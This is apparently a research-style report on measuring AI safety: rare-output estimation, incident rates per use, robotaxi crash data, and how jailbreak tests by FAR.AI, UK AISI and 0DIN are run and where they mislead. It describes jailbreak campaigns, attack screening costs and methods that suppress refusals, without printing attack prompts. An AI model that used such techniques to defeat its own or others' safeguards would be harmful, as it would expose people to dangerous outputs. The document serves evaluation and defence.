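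Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence if their attacks distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of 9, because 10% of unsafe models withstand the campaign, compared with 90% of safe ones. If the campaign instead broke 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't show how strongly a failed attack indicates safety.

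A campaign counts as a single trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones. To learn how often a campaign breaks unsafe models, testers have to try it on a model they already know to be unsafe. Timm and colleagues did something similar when they ran the same attacks on Grok and Gemini, which makes the toolkit's failure against GPT-5.6 Sol more informative. But that failure was far from proof that Sol was safe, since somebody else found a universal jailbreak for it in cybersecurity.

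### Measuring very rare outputs directly

Plain sampling is impractical for a failure that occurs once in a billion attempts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating such probabilities with far fewer runs. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about 65,000 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

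Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts. A researcher alters it so that one reply in ten is harmful, making each harmful reply 100,000 times more likely than in the original model. In 1,000 samples, about 100 replies are harmful. Each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 samples, or one in a million.

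Wu and Hilton also tested methods that, unlike importance sampling, need no examples of the failure. These methods record the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the extreme values that would produce the rare output. They were less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in them because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. They tested the methods only on tiny models, and the rare output was always a particular next token (a word or part of a word).

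Wu and Hilton varied the input, but work from 2026 mostly keeps the prompt fixed and measures how often random sampling produces a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random replies to each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The models' ranking also changed with the number of replies. One Llama model failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first but on more after 1,000 replies.

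To avoid generating so many replies, Angell and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make them less likely to refuse, and then applied the correction. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, where plain sampling would usually find no failures. But they also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be far off for a reworded version.

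In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated the probability of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. When the event was a single token appearing with a probability below one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores by making small changes to replies. In their tests, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

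Most of the events tested were appearances of particular tokens, because the true probabilities of these events are easier to check than those of harmful behaviour. A more serious limitation is that the altered model may learn only some of the ways an event can happen. The estimate will then usually be too low, and it may look stable because the missing cases never appear in the sample. A researcher could therefore measure one kind of harmful reply very precisely and miss a more common kind.

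*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged. It pauses replies partway through, copies those that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. Each copy gets a smaller weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. In one test on an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The gain is modest, but the method can reuse the same replies if the definition of harm changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition in one experiment, two rival methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while most versions of theirs were within about 2%.

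These methods need the model's internal values or its exact probabilities for each token. Outsiders can get both from an open-weight model, but for a closed model they depend on the developer for access.

### Copying, adaptation and updates

Of these estimators, only the 3/n bound can work when searchers copy each other, attackers adapt and models change. For it to work, testers must count each whole campaign as one trial and restart the count after every model update.

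Copying undermines both methods that rely on repeats. With copying, the capture-recapture total is at best a minimum. In the Good-Turing example, suppose one jailbreak goes viral and 200 more people paste it into the chatbot. The record now has 400 encounters but still 30 flaws seen once, so the estimate halves to 0.075. That may be right for the next person who pastes a prompt from social media, but it does not reassure us about the next person who invents one. The 3/n bound and the rare-output methods use only the tester's own samples, so other people's copying does not affect them.

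Attackers who adapt are a problem for the rare-output methods. An attacker who knows an input that would turn up by chance once in a billion times can use it every time, and Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to study rare failures. The Good-Turing estimate fails for a similar reason once flaws are fixed. If the developer blocks every flaw in the record, any later failure must be new, whatever the old record implied, and attackers who relied on the blocked prompts will start looking for others.

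The 3/n bound allows for adaptation within each campaign if each trial is a whole campaign, but the testing is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a given kind of expert campaign succeeds less than 5% of the time, testers would need to run 59 separate campaigns, each starting afresh, with no successes. The result would apply only to attackers of similar skill and to the version of the model tested.

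## Dividing failures by use

Testers can calculate a failure rate because they know how many attempts they made. Incident databases don't record how much a model was used, so anyone who wants a rate has to estimate that separately. Deciding what to count as use and finding figures for it are both hard.

### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations in a year. Users mention suicide in 100,000 of them, and the chatbot answers 10,000 of those badly. The next year, office workers start using it for spreadsheets and the total rises to 200 million conversations, but the other two numbers stay the same. Failures per conversation have halved, yet the chatbot still answers badly in one in ten of the conversations where it can do this kind of harm. The right denominator here is conversations in which a user mentions suicide.

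Mengesha and colleagues require analysts to choose the denominator first by filling in a standard question: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happened in this period? Different failures need different denominators, and the figure that is easiest to find is often unsuitable.

| Failure | Matching denominator | Easier figure | Problem with the easier figure |
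|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures someone | Miles driven without a human driver | Number of cars | A parked car counts as much as one that drives all day |
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations in which a user raises the subject | All users | Most users never raise it |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a false face-recognition match | Arrests that began with a match | Share of places where police use the technology | A force that runs one search counts as much as one that runs thousands |

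For wrongful arrests, Mengesha and colleagues had to use the easier figure, because nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run. That figure was itself extrapolated from a survey that ended in 2020. They also had no reliable estimate of the number of wrongful arrests, so they declined to say whether the technology had become more or less dangerous.

### Chatbots and self-harm

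They did reach a conclusion about chatbots that encourage or fail to discourage self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. Judged by these counts alone, the problem grew sixfold or nearly tenfold.

To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They interpolated linearly between these figures, assumed that 18% of users were in the US, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. They arrived at 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied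 that share to every week and every chatbot to estimate the number of at-risk conversations.

They based the number of bad responses on OpenAI's own grading of its models. They assumed the share of bad responses was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after two updates to the model.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
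| Bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per at-risk conversation | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 times |

By these estimates, chatbots gave fewer bad responses per at-risk conversation, but the total rose by two-thirds because many more people were using them. Nobody knows how many of these responses led to self-harm.

The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grades. If the true share of at-risk users were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, conversations and bad responses would both double and the rate would stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues entered the 2024 rate of 60% directly. Their 2025 rate is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by how many people used chatbots in each part of the year.

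OpenAI graded its models on "challenging" conversations, which may be harder than typical ones, and published no grades for models older than GPT-4o. Models can also get worse over long conversations, and some users choose an older model. The boldest assumption is that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of users fell to about 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If ChatGPT had 60% of the at-risk conversations in 2025 and the other chatbots had not improved at all, the overall rate of bad responses would be 44% instead of 33%, and the total would be 5.3 million.

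The rise in the total depends on a different guess, that the 0.15% share measured in October 2025 also held in 2024. If the share had been 0.25% throughout 2024, both years would have had 4 million bad responses.

Mengesha and colleagues allow for such errors by giving each total an uncertainty factor. The factor for bad responses is 2, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true number lies between half and double the estimate. The factor for at-risk conversations is 1.5. They chose both factors by rough judgement. A program then repeatedly draws random values for the four totals and classifies each draw.

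| Verdict | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating | Exposure rose, harm per exposure fell | 58.6% |
| Unclassifiable | The direction is too uncertain | 31.6% |
| Escalating | Exposure and harm per exposure both rose | 9.8% |

The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws in which the rate fell. Their formulas imply that the rate fell by more than about 5% in 82% of draws and rose by more than about 5% in 14%. To penalise uncertainty about the direction, they treat only the difference, about 69%, as classifiable and divide it between the verdicts. The result is sensitive to the guessed factors. With a factor of 3 for bad responses, "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the most likely verdict, at 49%.

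The program also treats errors in the two totals as independent, although one total was the starting point for the other. In about a tenth of its draws for 2024, bad responses outnumber at-risk conversations, which is impossible. The probabilities are therefore best read as a rough statement of confidence. The case for a lower rate is only as strong as the evidence that OpenAI's updates worked and that other companies made similar progress.

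### An index for frontier AI as a whole

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to do the same for all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They wanted an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile. No one has a count of all failures or all uses, so they built an index of each from the public figures they could find, setting every series to 1 in 2023 and averaging the series within each index.

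The incident index has four parts: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits involving generative AI, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The company series combine figures such as banned accounts, content moderation and reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures.

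By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio without each series and then without each pair of series. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions, and removing any single series left it between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It rose sharply when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own figures, but this was partly because those figures are incomplete for 2023.

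This test shows that the fall does not come from one odd series, but it cannot detect a bias that several series share. The database depends on journalists and volunteers, and the lawsuits depend on lawyers. Neither group could handle nineteen times as many cases in 2025 as in 2023, so these two series would probably have lagged behind usage even if AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the database is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy, which would exaggerate the fall.

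Trout and colleagues also acknowledge biases that work in the opposite direction. A company that invests in detection finds more violations, and its figures include cases where it prevented harm, such as by banning an account before its owner did any damage. The usage index has problems too, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. Trout and colleagues call the incident index "a very noisy signal" because it mixes actual harm, thwarted attempts and unproven allegations. Because they have only three yearly data points, they don't claim statistical significance.

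One comparison by Trout and colleagues matches failures and use much more closely, because both figures come from OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about 12%. The full index fell by an average of more than half per year. Better detection at OpenAI may be hiding some improvement, as Trout and colleagues suggest, but the gap between the two declines is a reason to trust the direction of the index much more than the size of its fall.

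### Crashes per mile

Driving automation has done more to measure exposure than any other field of AI. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes involving two kinds of system. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, are meant to do all the driving. Level 2 driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a human watches the road.

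The companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. In the guidance published with the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA therefore warns that it has not adjusted any manufacturer's count for exposure and that a company may have more crashes because its vehicles drive many more miles. In an earlier summary, NHTSA wrote that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric" because several companies could report the same crash.

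The counts also depend on access to vehicle data. Some cars automatically send crash details to their maker, while other makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites Ford, which learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month later.

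Mengesha and colleagues divided the number of reports for automated driving systems by an estimate of total miles driven. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%, partly because they trusted the crash counts to within about 10%. But in June 2025, NHTSA set a minimum level of damage for reporting minor crashes and mostly stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. Some of the fall may therefore come from the new rules, and finding out how much would require applying them to the 2024 reports.

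The crash rate depends on the source of the crash reports as well as the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the AI Incident Database instead of NHTSA's reports and found only 1.67 incidents per million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. This rate should if anything be too high, because the incidents came from several places but the miles came only from California. It is much lower than 9.4, probably because few minor crashes make the news. The rate fell over time, but by too little to rule out chance.

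The most careful figures are for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Vehicles in crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
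| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo has to report almost every crash, but NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for this. If the 32% estimate is right, the human rate without this correction would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, though some of those probably go unreported too, so the comparison may understate its advantage in those categories.

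The units also have to match. Across the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its figure with the 1.9 rather than the 3.3 would make its cars look much worse than they are.

Some miles are also more dangerous than others. The injury rate for human drivers is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a company could improve its overall rate by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect where its cars drive, but lacks the data to do the same for time of day.

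These are a company's figures about its own product, although the method follows a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, checked the result by removing robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The two opposite corrections give almost the same figure for injuries, which is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is not due to differences in reporting.

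The IIHS researchers also kept 50 crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, two other robotaxi companies. They cannot tell from those counts which company's cars were safer, because only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to make every company report its monthly miles by location. Until then, researchers can compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. This comparison can show, for example, whether a larger share of robotaxi crashes happens at junctions, but not how often robotaxis crash.

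### Why misuse has no usable denominator

Dividing by use makes sense for accidents because every mile or conversation carries some chance of one, but deliberate misuse depends on the few people who attempt it. Suppose two chatbots each attract 20 people who are able and determined to use them to write malware, and 5 succeed on each. If one chatbot has a billion conversations a month and the other a million, the first looks a thousand times safer per conversation. But a quarter of the capable attackers succeed on each chatbot, so the two are equally unsafe per attacker.

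The relevant exposure is therefore the number of capable attackers and how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues looked for such figures on AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams and found none good enough. Attackers do not identify themselves, and most of their failed attempts leave no public record.

For cyberattacks on large financial firms, the best source was the telecom company Verizon's yearly report on security incidents. Of the incidents it recorded at these firms, 87% were successful data breaches in one year and 96% in the next. Those percentages probably overstate how often attacks succeed, since firms seem likely to deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators only after a breach. Successful attacks on large firms are also hard to count, because Verizon did not know the size of the firm for most breaches in the financial sector. Recorded breaches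 at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

The rate of scams can rise or fall depending on the denominator. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of American adults online barely changed, so complaints per potential victim rose by about half. But if scammers made three times as many attempts in 2025, complaints per attempt fell by about half. Nobody knows how many attempts they made, how many involved deepfakes, or how many victims did not complain. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to the authorities or a consumer body.

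Even a perfect count of attackers would be harder to use than a count of miles driven, because attackers can choose the model that is easiest to break. If a developer strengthens its safeguards, some attackers will move to a rival's model. Misuse then falls for the first model and rises for the rival's, even though the rival's model has not changed. AI can also increase the number of capable attackers by reducing the skill an attack requires.

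Developers of closed models can count the attackers they catch. Verizon's 2026 report draws on 793 malicious users whom Anthropic identified between March 2025 and February 2026. That number leaves out everyone Anthropic missed, and it would rise if the company got better at detection. Developers of open-weight models cannot produce even a partial count of attackers who run the models on their own computers.

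## Testing models with equal effort

Nobody can count the attackers a model faces, but a tester can send the same attacks to every model and judge all the replies by the same rules. Each model then gets equal search effort, and the tester counts every failure they detect. A model's fame, its developer's bounty terms and the interests of journalists no longer affect the result.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

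For its AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four closed models in July 2026. The testers used the developers' paid interfaces, so they tested each model together with the filters around it.

Timm and colleagues assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Combining every request with all 1,500 attacks on all four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so they tested the attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full 72. An attack that passed all three rounds counted as a universal jailbreak for that model in that domain. This shortcut misses few universal jailbreaks, because an attack that works on 75% of requests would fail the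 first round only about 3% of the time.

The conditions were not quite equal, because in the first round Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two models ran at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against Fable 5 and Sol, the two models that came out ahead.

The headline costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the money spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Grok's 63 jailbreaks therefore imply total spending of about $3,650, and Gemini's 18 imply about $5,000. Each model faced 1,000 random attacks, so testing one attack cost about $3.65 on Grok and $5 on Gemini. Gemini withstood 3.5 times as many attacks per jailbreak as Grok, but the cost per jailbreak was 4.8 times as high because it depends on the price of access as well as the strength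 of the safeguards. If a developer doubled its prices, its model would appear twice as secure by this measure, even with the same safeguards.

Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one succeeds

This attacker screens each attack on 8 requests and uses 103 queries to confirm each attack that looks promising. The estimate is higher if the successful attacks are minor variants of one idea, because they then represent fewer distinct flaws. A less careful attacker skips the screening and runs all 103 queries on every attack.

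| Model | Average spending per jailbreak | Attacker who screens (median domain) | Attacker who doesn't screen (median domain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $164 | $925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $393 | $3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

All three methods rank the models in the same order, but they give different results for domains. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, reports that breaking Grok costs $24 in cyber, its weakest domain. For the attacker who screens, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemistry is the cheapest, at $102. This is probably because the second method discounts near-duplicates and attacks that barely pass.

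The launch post also says that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, since no attack on Grok 4.5 reached the 75% threshold in biology. Expert attacks had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the previous version, Grok 4.3, so SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened the model's defenses in that domain. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

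The $14,200 figure is the 3/n bound converted into dollars. It is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, because it depends on the amount of testing. If ten times as many attacks had all failed, the bound would have been about ten times as high. The result doesn't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Sol.

The leaderboard also doesn't show how often the safeguards block ordinary users' harmless requests. When Timm and colleagues sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked every one before the model began to answer. A filter that blocked all questions about chemistry would do equally well on the chemical requests, and the test included no harmless questions to show that it blocks too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses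 with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's fixed attacks, the experts can adapt their approach to a model's replies. In the institute's best-known result, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours between two models released six months apart.

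The time needed to break a single model varies almost as widely, depending on the request. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break with requests about biological weapons and about ten minutes with requests for other harmful content. Some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to break, and others' took about five hours. He attributes the progress to targeted investment in filters and training. In a contest the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

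Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". In his own example, the ten-minute result came from a public attack his team already knew, so somebody else had done most of the searching. Leaving out that earlier work makes the rise to seven hours look larger than it was. But his team also develops better attacks as defences improve, so if the seven-hour campaign had the more skilled attackers, the comparison understates how much the defences improved.

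Luck also affects the comparison if each model's time to break comes from a single campaign. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, and two models are equally hard to break. The probability that one takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(r + 1). A gap of at least tenfold, like the one between 30 minutes and five hours, would appear by chance 18% of the time. A gap of at least 42-fold, like the one between ten minutes and seven hours, would appear about 5% of the time. More campaigns would reduce the uncertainty, but each would need experts who had not seen the earlier attacks.

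UK AISI says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to compare specific models or developers. The 40-fold rise it reports is evidence that some safeguards have become much stronger, but it applies only to certain kinds of malicious request.

### Replaying a catalogue

A method that takes less work is to collect jailbreaks that have worked before and try them all on each new model. 0DIN does this with the catalogue from its bounty programme. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 entries worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Claude Fable 5. He concludes that each release has been harder to break than the last.

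The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the share of it that 0DIN had tried. If 0DIN got its 11 successes from only a tenth of the entries, the full catalogue would produce about 110 at the same rate, more than the count for Opus 4.8.

Even in a complete run, a fall might not mean that the model had become more robust in general, because a developer can block the exact prompts it knows about without fixing the underlying weakness. Timm and colleagues expected this, so they mostly wrote new prompts based on published ideas instead of copying the published prompts.

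The count of working tricks can also fall because a catalogue contains tricks selected for working on earlier models. Suppose there are 1,000 possible tricks, and each has a 20% chance of working on any given model, regardless of whether it works on other models. Researchers search the old model thoroughly and catalogue the 200 that work on it. When they replay those 200 on a new, equally weak model, only about 40 work. The count has dropped by 80%, although about 200 of the 1,000 possible tricks work on the new model too. Real models from one developer resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still favour the newest model.

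But old jailbreaks don't stop working by themselves. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak made for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. Anthropic therefore probably did some work that contributed to the fall for Claude, whether it addressed only the known prompts or also the weaknesses behind them.

Testers could tell the two apart by replaying each entry along with several rewordings. If only the rewordings work, the developer has just blocked a prompt, but if nothing works, it has probably dealt with the weakness. FAR.AI's toolkit is a partial test of this kind because it builds new attacks from old ideas. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which suggests real robustness, at least in the five domains tested. But it also found none for Opus 4.8, on which 91 of 0DIN's entries worked. These results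 don't conflict, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working on three quarters of those in a dangerous domain. But since FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for either model, it can't confirm the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities being estimated are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that the test's requests and judge measure those quantities accurately.

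A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model failed the first condition. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the method that scored 89%, the researchers generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick out the most harmful. They generated only one reply per request for the other. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

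1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The same request would therefore add an average of 0.98 successes to one method's total and 0.01 to the other's, even if the methods were equally good.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of 49 replies was harmful, the rate rose as the settings made the model's replies more random. Greater randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and gave many others a small chance instead of almost none. The average for a single reply stayed about the same, but a request with a small chance on each try is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

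Repeating a harmful request many times can work about as well as using a jailbreak. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, and the best had a success rate of 88% on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that model the same 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. The two studies used slightly different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the 17 methods scored below 60%. A jailbreak tested over many tries should therefore be compared with repeating the plain request the same number of times.

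Many of those 160 requests also failed the second condition, because they were not harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that gives useful answers to harmless requests gets a worse safety score for it. FAR.AI had outside experts review the more technical half of its requests. The experts disagreed about some of the requests on chemistry and explosives, but the four models themselves classified nearly all 360 requests as harmful.

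Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models than FAR.AI's July results and clearly states that it measures the chance of a break within one attempt.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On chemical requests, Gemini 4 Neon breaks four times as often per attempt as GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and every request equally easy, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 95% of the time against Gemini and 51% of the time against Astra. The extra attempts would reduce the ratio from four to less than two without any change in either model.

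### When the judge is wrong

Tests on this scale need an automated judge, usually another language model, to decide which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of its errors:

measured rate = share of real successes detected × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In one of their examples, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. The measured failure rate is 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge wrongly flags more safe replies from the first and misses more real failures from the second. Judges' errors also differ between models in practice. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models.

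False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. To check FAR.AI's judge, people labelled 600 replies by hand. After a review of disagreements, the judge had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and raised a false alarm on 2.3% of the other replies. With those error rates, the formula gives these results:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Share of measured successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
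| 50% | 39% | 3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 21% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 97% |

A model that fails on 1% of attempts is ten times as easy to break as one that fails on 0.1%, but the judge's errors make their measured rates 3.0% and 2.4%. The measured rate depends more on the judge as safeguards improve.

In principle, a tester can solve the formula for the true rate. That requires precise error rates, and 600 labels are too few to provide them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so given a measured rate of 3%, the true rate could be from zero to about 2.5%. When successes are this rare, it is safer for people to check every reply that the judge flags.

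False alarms affect FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks much less, because an attack has to succeed on at least 54 of 72 requests. A judge that wrongly flags about one safe reply in 43 will almost never do so 54 times out of 72. Missed successes are a bigger problem. At the average error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to be measured at 75%, so the real threshold is stricter than the stated 75%.

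In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only 67% on average and usually fail the test. This may partly explain why no attack passed in biology for any of the four models, but it can't be the whole reason, because expert attacks did pass in biology for Grok 4.3. The judge probably misses fewer of the detailed replies that the best attacks produce.

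Timm and colleagues argue that the jailbreaks the judge missed don't affect the ranking, since it missed similar shares for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The share is unknown for the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. People checked 100 replies from each, and the review left no real jailbreaks from which to calculate a share. The checkers had first labelled five of GPT-5.5's replies as jailbroken, all of which the judge had passed as safe, and reviewers later reversed all five labels. The reviewers did not know the judge's verdicts, but they saw only the replies on which the judge and the checkers had disagreed. Such a review can only increase agreement between the two, so it may make the judge look more accurate than it is.

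The judge also checks only whether a reply is specific and relevant, and whether it contains the expected kinds of harmful information. It doesn't check whether the instructions would work.

### Attacks outside the toolkit

Testing every model with the same toolkit doesn't reproduce the threat each one faces, because real attackers choose methods that suit their target. FAR.AI's toolkit leaves out an important group of attacks, those that search for a weakness by adjusting to the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but acknowledge that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results therefore probably overstate the safety of Fable 5 and Sol more than that of Grok and Gemini.

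This makes the low prices more reliable than the high ones. If the toolkit can break Grok for $58, other methods can only lower that price for someone who has the toolkit. But the figure of more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and Sol covers only attacks built from this toolkit, and another method could cost far less. The seven hours in the institute's result, for example, would cost $1,400 if an expert charged $200 an hour. That result was for an earlier model, so $1,400 is not an estimate for Fable 5 or Sol, but it shows how much the choice of method can matter.

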